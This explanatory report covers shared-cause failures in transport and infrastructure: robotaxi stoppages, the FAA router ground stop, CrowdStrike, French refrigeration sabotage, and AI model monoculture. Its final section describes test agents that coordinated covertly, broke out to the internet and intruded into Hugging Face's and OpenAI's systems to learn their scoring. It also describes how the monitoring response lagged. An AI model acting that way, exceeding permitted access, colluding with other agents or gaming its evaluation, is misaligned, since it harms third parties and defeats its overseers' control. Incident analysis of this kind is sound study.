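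In Wuhan, China, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis reportedly stopped in traffic on the evening of March 31, 2026. Some passengers said they were stuck for more than an hour. Police reported no injuries and gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause, which could mean a fault in the cars' software, in a central computer or in the connection between them. Because so many cars stopped on the same evening without a citywide power cut, a shared fault is more likely than a hundred separate ones.

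Stopped driverless taxis are harder to clear than stopped cars with drivers. A driver can follow a police officer's hand signals or reverse out of an ambulance's way. A driverless car needs working software, a remote worker with a connection to it, or somebody who can reach it in person. Since July 2026, a California law passed before the San Francisco power cut has required operators to provide an emergency phone line and to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official request. The two-minute rule would do little for a car that had lost its connection.

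### The US ground stop of November 13, 2026

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so air traffic control has to stop traffic before it takes off. In a ground stop, waiting aircraft stay on the ground while those already flying continue to an airport. If every flight lasted two hours and departures were evenly spaced, half the aircraft in the air would land within an hour of a ground stop and the rest within two. The number of aircraft for controllers to manage would fall steadily, even if nobody had repaired anything.

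The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide on November 13, 2026, after a fault in the network that carries its radar and radio signals. L3Harris, a defence contractor, operates the network, which connects radar sites and radio transmitters with 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude aircraft.

| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 21 | An L3Harris technician tries to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and fails |
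| November 13 | The technician returns and completes the installation |
| About 3:30 p.m. | Radio and radar links become unstable, and the FAA stops departures |
| 8:15 p.m. | Departures resume |
| November 15 | The FAA names El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, as possible sources |
| December 1 and 2 | FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy testify to Congress |

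The router, a device that directs data through a network, was meant to help older equipment communicate with newer fibre-optic lines. Bedford testified that it couldn't configure itself because the main fibre line had a fault that the technician didn't know about. The technician "ultimately forced it through", according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, and a flood of messages spread from a backup copper line. The FAA's older equipment was soon receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.

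Duffy put more emphasis on the router's settings, which he said had created a "loop of data", according to WPXI's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. His description resembles a broadcast storm, a known type of failure in which a router sends copies of a message down several lines, other routers copy it again, and some copies return to where they started. If the messages' spread rate is above 1, the traffic grows until the equipment can't handle it.

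The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose Juniper division made the new one, said it had worked as the installer configured it. Cisco, which made the older routers, concluded that L3Harris had used a broadcasting feature in the wrong part of the network, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. Duffy and Cisco both said the two can work together if properly integrated. Each company has a reason to blame another, but in all the accounts, messages from the new equipment overwhelmed the old.

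WHDH's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* reports that technicians had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without trouble. That record is limited evidence of safety, because if each installation had a 1% chance of causing a flood, there would be a 50% chance of seeing none in 68. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, and at that rate about 36 of the installations would cause a flood. The Amarillo router, installed a few weeks before the one in Arkansas, had also malfunctioned.

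### Why the danger stayed small

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all of them landed safely. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that some radio frequencies and radar feeds worked throughout the network failure, so controllers could still talk to pilots and track aircraft. The ground stop then reduced the number of aircraft relying on those weakened links. The FAA let critical military, police and medical flights continue.

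Conditions were worse in some places than the national description suggests. A controller at the Chicago centre said on the radio that the centre had lost "all frequencies and automation for handoffs and strips", according to AviationPros' *FAA Issues Nationwide Ground Stop*. A handoff passes responsibility for an aircraft from one controller to another, and strips record each flight's details. Without automation, controllers have to coordinate handoffs themselves, which is slower and leaves more room for mistakes.

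Controllers had other ways to reach pilots, including backup and emergency radio frequencies, text messages, satellite links and coloured lights shone from control towers, according to Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights*. These methods have worked in earlier failures, though sometimes after a gap. In May 2025, the Denver centre lost its main and backup frequencies for about 90 seconds, and controllers used an emergency frequency instead, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Air traffic controllers in Denver scramble to use backups after losing communications*.

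That spring, controllers responsible for flights to and from Newark, New Jersey, twice lost both radar and radio for up to 90 seconds because a backup line didn't take over immediately. ABC News' *This redundant aviation safety net helps keep planes safe* explains that radar coverage overlaps, so a controller at another centre may be able to step in. This safeguard is strong when one centre fails, but it was weaker in November 2026, when 17 of the 22 centres were unstable, including many of the neighbours that might have helped.

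### Why the disruption was national

The radio site in Arkansas could affect centres across the country because they all relied on the same network. The backup lines offered limited protection. Bedford said the flood of messages had started on a backup line, and controllers reported trouble on both primary and backup lines. A backup line protects against a cut cable, but a flood of messages can disable both lines if they connect to the same routers.

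Stopping flights only in the areas of the 17 unstable centres would have made little difference. A flight through two randomly chosen centres would have only about a 4% chance of both being among the five unaffected ones. Real routes aren't random, and some short flights stay within one centre's area, but most long ones would have reached an unstable centre.

Cisco said the disruption lasted longer because L3Harris was slow to notice the instability. According to the Wall Street Journal report, hours passed before an FAA employee helped trace the problem to El Dorado. L3Harris then blocked traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, which restored a boundary between the likely sources and the rest of the network. A router upgrade had also disrupted flights in November 2009, and an FAA report found that a system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers had failed.

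The disruption continued into the following days because the same aircraft may fly several routes a day and crews may be stuck in the wrong city. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* gives the FAA's figure of about 12,462 cancellations on November 13, including 9,082 by major airlines. At least 827 flights were diverted, 670 of which returned to their departure airports. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports more than 18,000 cancellations and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

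The FAA says the ground stop didn't cause all of the first day's cancellations, and other data support this. About 11,000 flights were due to leave US airports after 4 p.m., according to figures from the analytics company Cirium cited in Arab News' *Flights halted at airports across US*. The FAA's total for cancellations that day is higher, even though more than 8,000 flight operations resumed that evening, so it must include flights cancelled for other reasons or types of flight that Cirium didn't count.

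Officials looked for a link to AI because the FAA had extended a new AI planning tool to all 22 centres only three days earlier. Bedford said they saw "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to Hindustan Times' *L3Harris, contractor that revamped Trump’s Qatar-gifted jet, questioned by Sean Duffy*. The FAA also found no evidence of a cyberattack, but an attacker who could put harmful equipment or settings on the same network might cause a similar flood. The transport department's inspector general audited the FAA's 45 high-impact computer systems and found missing security controls and poor tracking of weaknesses, according to FedScoop's *FAA at higher risk of cyberattack given lagging security, transparency, watchdog finds* (2026).

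After the failure, technicians turned off the broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers. The FAA also suspended further installations, according to Travel Noire (2026), and said it would reconsider when contractors do maintenance at remote sites. Maintenance at 3 a.m. could still flood the network, but far fewer aircraft would be in the air. Duffy asked the inspector general to investigate L3Harris and the FAA's oversight of it. He also suggested hiring another company to help monitor the network, and said replacing L3Harris could create more risk, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

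The official explanation could still change. Bedford called his account preliminary, and Duffy said L3Harris had withheld its network activity records. The company said FAA officials had been able to examine them since November 14. Bedford and Duffy were also asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, which gave them a reason to stress the age of the equipment. The new router and the way it was installed seem to have mattered at least as much as the equipment's age.

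### Falling back on older methods

Satellite navigation can fail even when an aircraft's own equipment is working. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Those signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a much closer transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to produce a false position (spoofing).

In April 2024, interference with the Global Positioning System (GPS) forced two Finnair flights to turn back from Tartu, Estonia, to Helsinki. The danger was small because the pilots could recognise the problem and had enough fuel to return. Most airports have landing aids that don't need GPS, but the approach to Tartu relied on it, so Finnair suspended the route for about a month until the airport had set up an alternative.

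A port can also fall back on slower methods, but only while it has space for containers. On November 10, 2023, DP World Australia, which handles about 40% of the country's container trade, detected intruders in its network and disconnected the network from the internet. Ships could still unload at its terminals in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Fremantle, but trucks couldn't collect the containers because the systems that managed collection were offline. About 30,000 containers had built up by the time the terminals reopened three days later.

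Storage space is a buffer in such a case. If a yard with room for 15,000 more containers receives 5,000 a day and none leave, it fills up in three days, and unloading then has to stop too. Neither the Tartu interference nor the Australian intrusion had any reported link to AI.

| Case | What failed | Fallback | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco taxis, 2025 | Traffic lights, then timely remote help | Remote workers answer cars one at a time | The number of workers |
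| US air traffic, 2026 | Some radio and radar links | Working links and emergency frequencies | Too little capacity for normal traffic |
| Tartu flights, 2024 | GPS | Return to Helsinki | No other way to land until the airport set one up |
| Australian ports, 2023 | Systems for truck collection | Unload ships and store the containers | Space in the yard |

In all four cases, the fallback could handle less traffic than the system it replaced. The reduced capacity is enough to bring 3,500 aircraft down safely, but not to run a normal day's flights. Transport companies could prepare by deciding in advance which journeys matter most, as the FAA did when it let medical flights continue. They also need staff who practise the older methods, since a controller who has coordinated handoffs only through a computer may be much slower without one.

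### Where AI is entering traffic control

The FAA's AI planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), entered limited use around Washington, D.C., on September 21, 2026. The FAA announced the tool's extension to all 22 regional centres on November 10. Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

The FAA's SMART planning tool combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing levels, to predict where too many aircraft will need the same airspace. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to local facilities. Managers there decide whether to follow them, and human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA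 says SMART can't take control of an aircraft, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*.

A bad recommendation is therefore more likely to cause delays than a collision. The remaining danger is that several centres act on the same error. If SMART predicted that a storm would pass north of Chicago and it passed south instead, they might send flights into the same bad weather. Local managers could reject the advice only if they had another forecast and time to compare the two.

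The early results are too small to show much about safety or efficiency. The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights in its first seven weeks and saved an average of 10 minutes per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day and 30 hours saved in total. In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety tests and training, and the November announcement didn't address those questions. The controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or introducing the tool, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

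The same contract includes a second system, Flow Management Data and Services, that may be harder to do without. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) says this system will be the new "technological backbone" of the command centre. Managers can ignore a recommendation from SMART and keep their existing plan, but if the system supplying the command centre's basic data failed, they would need a separate copy of the flight schedules and a practised way to use it.

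AI can adjust how long each traffic light stays green. The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. A well-designed junction has a simple safeguard that doesn't depend on the timing software. In the United States, this is a separate device that switches all the lights to flashing red if two conflicting directions get a green at once. A faulty AI program could still cause long queues across a city, but it couldn't hold conflicting lights at green unless that device also failed.

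## Shared software, equipment and AI models

Shared software, equipment and AI models can lead to common-cause failures, which boundaries between regions or sectors cannot stop. If an airline in Atlanta and a hospital in Berlin use the same software, one mistake by the supplier can shut down both at once, even though they have no physical or financial connection.

The damage can begin with a faulty update that a supplier sends to all its customers, a weakness that attackers exploit wherever they find the product, or the breakdown of a service that many customers need at once. In each case, the damage spreads among the supplier's customers, wherever they are located.

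### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. AI had no known role in the failure. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of the computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed operations, and the outage also disrupted banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres.

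CrowdStrike's Falcon program checks for signs of an attack and regularly receives small files that describe new threats. Falcon supplied 20 pieces of information for each check, but one new file required it to examine a 21st. Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program had never read that position, and CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch.

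Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, so its failure crashed the whole computer, whereas an ordinary program can crash without doing so. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair computers that had already received it. Staff had to visit many of them in person to delete the file.

No computer made another one crash, so separating networks would not have helped. Differences between computers limited the harm. Apple and Linux machines kept working, as did Windows machines that used other security software, ran an older version of Falcon, or were switched off during those 78 minutes.

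Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million, while other large US airlines recovered sooner. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage affected fewer than one in a hundred Windows computers, but it was very costly and reached many countries because large organisations in critical sectors were more likely than households to use the product.

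### The attack on French supermarket refrigeration

On the night of October 11–12, 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration equipment across France and set off its defrost cycle, which uses heat to melt ice. Temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). Stores had to throw away fresh and frozen food, and the attack caused at least 15 fires. The supermarket chain Intermarché reported losses of tens of millions of euros in one day.

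The stores attacked included at least 300 Intermarché and Netto stores, more than 100 Coopérative U stores and 80 Carrefour stores, according to early figures in Gulf News' *Hackers raise supermarket fridge temperatures to 50°C in massive cyberattack*. The total number of victims later rose to about 700, and France has roughly 10,000 supermarkets. Martin (2026) reports in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* that the victims also included butchers, a slaughterhouse and food-processing plants, so the share of supermarkets affected was probably a little below 7%.

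The other stores escaped largely because of the type and age of their equipment. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss said most of the affected devices were old products that no longer received security updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). Lazzaroni (2026), in *Danfoss au cœur de la cyberattaque qui fait chauffer les frigos d’Intermarché*, reported on the first day that the attackers had targeted versions before version 4. The devices also had to be open to remote control over a poorly secured connection, according to an Intermarché spokesperson cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. Only 80 of Carrefour's 6,000 stores, or 1.3%, were among the main victims.

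Differences between manufacturers gave less protection than the first reports suggested. Poireault found at least two affected stores that used Dixell devices (*French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*, 2026). The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI later named equipment from Danfoss, Copeland and Dixell (Zorz, *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*, 2026). Chris St. Meyers of the research group SentinelLABS blames the way stores exposed their equipment more than any one manufacturer's market share (Playtech.ro, *Atacurile cibernetice asupra supermarketurilor din Europa au provocat pierderi de milioane*, 2026). That fits the evidence, since choosing another brand does little to protect a store that still connects its equipment to the internet with a weak login.

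| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | French refrigeration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Faulty update | Sabotage |
| Shared weakness | Security software on Windows | Old controllers open to the internet |
| Extent | 8.5 million computers in many sectors | About 700 sites, mostly in food retail |
| What escaped | Other operating systems, older versions, and machines that were off | Most newer or unconnected controllers |

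On November 9, French authorities attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. They cited Farsi text, tools, and computers that the group had used to examine other industrial equipment. Iran denied involvement, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*. ANSSI found that the group had also targeted several small hydroelectric plants at the same time, causing moderate disruption.

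There is no confirmed evidence that the attackers used AI. UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets* reports that specialists thought the attackers had most likely used traditional methods against devices that did not need to be online. Alongside a warning that AI could make attacks cheaper, it reports that the security company Claroty had reproduced earlier Danfoss weaknesses in 28 minutes for $6. Investigators had not confirmed whether the attackers used any of those weaknesses.

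The French agency began alerting its European counterparts on October 12. Three weeks later, a second wave struck businesses in at least 11 European countries, Martin reports, and nobody has publicly established who was responsible. It covered a larger area but affected fewer stores in each chain:

- 23 ICA stores in Sweden, eight of which had to discard food
- 13 SuperValu stores in Ireland
- 15 Carrefour stores and five Spar stores in Belgium
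- seven Coop stores in Sweden
- "only a handful" of the 1,100 stores in the Finnish company Kesko's network, where the cause was still uncertain

TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators* is the source of the counts for ICA, Spar and Kesko, and also reports problems at dozens of Delhaize stores. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-Attack on Refrigeration Systems Hits Supermarkets Across Europe* (2026) says SuperValu traced its problems to one "specific model" and removed products in the 13 stores as a precaution. Attackers also targeted three sites of France's national blood service, but staff stopped that attack before it damaged any blood products.

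The warning may have reduced the second wave, but it didn't remove the weakness. One ICA owner was already replacing the security systems at his two stores when attackers reached them, according to HeadTopics' *European supermarkets hit by second wave of fridge cyberattacks across eight countries*. A supplier can publish a fix in a day, but thousands of owners may need months to install it, and a product that no longer receives updates has to be replaced.

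The French attack also partly weakens GovAI's argument that the need for coordination limits attacks on many targets. The attackers disrupted about 700 sites in one night because the sites were so alike that the same method worked repeatedly. But supermarket freezers are much less protected than a power grid, and the attackers had to keep control for only a few hours.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

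A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small computer used in many control systems. The same PLC model may be used in a water plant, a factory and a food store, so one weakness can affect several sectors as well as several countries.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued in August 2026 by five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA), warns of attacks on Siemens S7 controllers. It covers five product lines, including some safety controllers. The agencies list manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings as the most targeted sectors. They name no attacker and report no damage, but they think the activity is probably meant to study targets and prepare for later disruption.

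AI's reported role is more direct here than in the French case. According to the agencies, the attackers use AI to write attack programs from public information and disguise them as ordinary monitoring tools, "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". The claim is credible but hard for outsiders to check, because the agencies don't explain how they know that AI wrote the programs or measure how much time it saved.

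The weaknesses were already known. The attackers look for controllers that are open to the internet and have old software or poor passwords, much like the refrigeration equipment in France. Siemens lists earlier US warnings, including one in April that identified S7 controllers as possible targets. AI seems mainly to let more people exploit old weaknesses more quickly, which leaves less time for owners who are slow to fix them.

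### When the shared part is an AI model

Organisations can share an AI model without knowing it. A bank, a utility and a hospital may buy software from three companies whose products all send queries to the same model. If the developer changes the model, all three products may change on the same day. An input that misleads one copy of the model will probably mislead the others.

Algorithmic monoculture can cause economic harm even without a sudden failure. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that several firms can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own staff. In their model, firms take turns hiring from the same group of candidates, and those that use the same ranking also share its mistakes.

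For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to either firm. Chance decides which firm chooses first. Both the staff and the algorithm make random mistakes when they rank the candidates. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the staff and 0.46 for the algorithm, so the staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%.

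| Who ranks the candidates | Firm A's average gain | Firm B's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own staff | $62,100 | $62,100 |
| The algorithm for A, staff for B | $63,800 | $61,400 |
| The same algorithm for both | $61,800 | $61,800 |

Firms A and B each do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but if both use it, each gets $300 less than if both had relied on their staff. When the shared algorithm undervalues the best candidate, the firm that chooses second has no separate assessment to correct the mistake. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time with separate staff.

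The advantage of independence is small and can disappear. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time, sharing it would be better than using separate staff. The analysis also covers firms that choose from the same candidates, a different situation from two grid operators forecasting demand in different regions. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is a reason to doubt that the most accurate model is always the best choice for everybody, but it isn't evidence that sharing one will cause a disaster.

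### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using several models helps only if they fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on more than 350 language models, using their answers on two public leaderboards and a résumé-to-job matching task. The study counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match only a third of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same developer or with the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, a customer who adds a second supplier may therefore get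 less independence than expected.

Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer can be more plausible than the rest. The researchers point out that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, but they found similar results with two other measures. Models that agree on test questions won't necessarily fail at the same time in power companies or banks, where each organisation has its own data, instructions and safeguards.

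The 60% figure also isn't the chance that both models are wrong. Suppose a company uses a second model to check the first, and each is wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If the second is wrong in 40% of the cases that the first gets wrong, both are wrong in 2% of cases, eight times as many. The second model still catches most of the first one's errors, but a safety assessment that assumed independence would greatly underestimate how often both are wrong.

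### How concentrated the supply is

In a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a third of the AI uses that firms reported relied on an outside supplier. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, and the three most common cloud suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud suppliers.

These percentages are based on the names of suppliers and don't reflect the number or importance of the decisions they support. A model that summarises meetings counts the same as one that approves loans. The cloud figure matters because two models from different developers may run in the same company's data centres. A bank that buys both would be protected if one model gave bad answers, but it could lose both in a single outage.

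In November 2025, EU financial supervisors designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector, which puts them under direct oversight. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. There are far fewer public figures for electricity, water and transport. A utility may know which company sold it a forecasting program but not which model it uses, and regulators can't measure concentration until suppliers disclose which models their products use.

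### More suppliers or better ones

Every extra supplier adds costs, because a company needs to buy, test and secure another product and train people to use it. Each extra product also gives attackers another way in. A few large suppliers can afford specialist security teams, but many small organisations cannot. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, chief executive of the security company iCounter, describes a typical small utility as having one person who looks after everything from email to the plant's controllers.

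Suppose 100 utilities can either share one reliable supplier or split equally among ten less reliable ones. The reliable supplier has a 1% chance each year of a failure that shuts down all its customers. Each of the others has a 5% chance of such a failure, and they fail independently.

| Result in one year | One strong supplier | Ten weaker suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one supplier fails | 1% | 40% |
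| Expected number of utilities that fail | 1 | 5 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1% | About 10⁻¹³ |

If harm is proportional to the number of utilities that fail, the strong supplier causes a fifth as much harm on average as the ten weaker ones. But harm may grow faster than the number of failures, because utilities that fail together can't lend each other staff or equipment. If harm grows with the square of the number that fail in a year, the ten weaker suppliers cause about 27% less harm on average. The case for diversity therefore depends on both how often each supplier fails and how much neighbouring utilities can help each other.

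The refrigeration attacks are some evidence for both sides. All 23 affected ICA stores had connected their equipment outside the company's central network, which suggests that professional management protected the rest. The German chain Edeka, whose independent stores have no standard refrigeration system, had one store affected, in Reisbach, according to HeadTopics. The comparison between the chains is not controlled, since the attackers may have found more targets in one country.

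A reasonable compromise is to use strong suppliers for normal work and keep a simple fallback that shares nothing with them. A utility whose AI forecast fails could use yesterday's demand adjusted for temperature. That forecast would be less accurate, but it would not depend on the AI company, its cloud provider or a second model with similar errors.

### Updating in stages

A staged update goes to a small share of customers first and reaches the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to a random 1% of the 8.5 million computers that later crashed, and stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed. That many failures would be a nuisance if they were scattered across the world, but could be a disaster if they were concentrated in one country's hospitals, so it matters which customers get the update first.

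The first stage also has to last long enough for faults to be noticed. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the file, so a system that automatically began the next stage after an hour could have spread the fault before anybody stopped it. A safer system waits until the first group of computers has restarted and reported that it is working. Many of CrowdStrike's customers had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon, but that setting didn't apply to the small threat files. The company later introduced staged releases for those files and gave customers more control over them.

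Delaying an update that protects against attacks leaves computers exposed for longer. Suppose one update in 1,000 is as bad as CrowdStrike's. Releasing updates in stages then prevents an average of 8,415 crashes per update. If a day's delay lets attackers into more than 8,415 computers per update, and a break-in does as much harm as a crash, sending every update immediately would be safer. The first stage might last an hour for a fix to a weakness that attackers are already using, while a change to the program's appearance could wait a week.

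Releasing an update to a small group of customers may not reveal a fault. If an AI company has 200 utility customers, a release to 1% of them reaches two, and a fault that affects a tenth of all customers would have a 19% chance of appearing. AI errors can also be harder to notice than a crash. A utility may need several hot evenings to discover that a new model underestimates demand. Operators have more chances to find such errors if they run the new model alongside the old one without letting it make decisions.

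Releasing updates in stages does not protect against a weakness that has been in a product for years. The French attackers exploited old versions, whereas CrowdStrike's fault did not affect some computers running old versions. Owners who never update avoid bad updates but become easier targets, so running a mix of versions helps only while all of them are still secure.

### Working offline

Disconnecting equipment from the internet would have blocked the remote attack on supermarket refrigeration. Coop in Sweden did this at its affected stores, and the US agencies CISA and the FBI urged operators to take industrial refrigeration controllers offline, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026). Frank Groenewegen, a security expert at Deloitte, cautioned that disconnection doesn't fix the underlying flaw, HeadTopics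 reports.

Taking equipment offline means nobody can monitor or repair it remotely. If a freezer breaks down at midnight, a remote engineer may save the food, but an offline store might not notice until morning. Suppose a breakdown like this costs a store €20,000 once every five years, or €4,000 a year on average. If an attack would cost €100,000, going offline saves money only when the yearly chance of an attack is above 4%. A private connection with strong logins could keep most of the benefit of remote service, but it costs more to install.

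A fixed limit built into the equipment is sometimes cheaper. For example, a separate switch that stopped a heater at a set temperature would still work if an attacker controlled the main computer. Like a protective relay on a power grid, the switch needs its own sensor, because an attacker could falsify the main computer's temperature readings. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Claroty showed in August 2026 that an attacker could make one Danfoss controller display false temperatures.

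An organisation can also run an AI model on its own computers, so that the model keeps working if the developer's service or the internet connection fails. This requires expensive hardware and people to maintain it, and an old copy may lack important corrections. Local copies of the same model also share the same errors, and the developer may be unable to withdraw the copies during an emergency.

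### How power, telecoms and payments fail together

Electricity, communications and payments have different suppliers, but each needs the others. A mobile mast needs electricity, a card payment usually needs a working network, and a grid operator needs communications to restore power. Batteries and generators keep services running for a while after a power cut, so these dependencies are not immediately visible.

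Suppose a city loses power. Its mobile masts have batteries for four hours, its shops have generator fuel for 12, and the bank's data centre has enough for 48. Card payments that use the mobile network need all three, so they stop after four hours. Doubling the masts' batteries would keep payments going for another four hours, but extra fuel at the bank would not help. A regulator that checked only the bank would miss the masts' shorter reserve.

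The effects can then make it harder to restore the grid. Petrol stations need electricity to run their pumps, and drivers may be unable to pay for fuel. Without fuel, backup generators stop and repair crews can't travel. Without phones, the crews may not know which lines are safe to switch on. A three-hour blackout might cause none of these problems, while a 12-hour one could cause all of them, so the damage can grow much faster than the length of the outage.

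In July 2022, staff at the Canadian phone and internet company Rogers removed a filter during a network upgrade, and a flood of routing information overwhelmed the company's central routers. AI had no known role in the failure. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many couldn't call emergency services. Interac, the country's debit card network, stopped working nationwide because it depended on Rogers, although the banks still had power and money. Customers of other phone companies could still make calls but couldn't pay by debit card.

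The repair was slower because Rogers employees also relied on the company's own network to communicate. Afterwards, Interac said it would add another network supplier, and Canada's large phone companies agreed to carry one another's emergency calls during a major outage. A second supplier is especially useful here because its network can still carry payments when a mistake at the first company disables that company's network.

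## Stopping an AI system during an incident

Switching off an AI system may take a single command, but somebody first has to notice the harm, work out which system is causing it and have the authority to give that command. They then have to warn others who are exposed and decide when it is safe to restart it. The system's operator, the model's developer, the cloud provider whose computers run it and the government can each do part of this.

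In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. There is an unusually detailed record of the response. The hack caused no known injuries and cut off no essential service, so it is better evidence of how quickly people respond than of severe harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software weaknesses, on an internal research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt,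 of the AI safety group Redwood Research, concluded that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the test would score them.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* counts about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents reached was a set of answers to cybersecurity challenges.

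| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service, and takes it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet, as some had in May |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| July 12, about 1:30 a.m. | Many of the agents stop at the same time |
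| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19, 12:03 p.m. | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| July 19, 5:37 p.m. | OpenAI begins to stop the test |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs that stopped on July 12. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so this was probably luck. Hugging Face then ended the attack on its own systems, but on July 19 the agents were still breaking into OpenAI's.

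### Noticing the harm

The operator is usually best placed to notice that an agent is misbehaving. OpenAI was both operator and developer, but it took 22 days from the alert on June 27 to begin stopping the test permanently. Poor communication between two companies can't explain that delay. A month before the alert, an internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered.

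Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, its AI-based tools connected several weak signals, but the resulting alert wasn't marked as critical and didn't immediately page the on-call team. The attack also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

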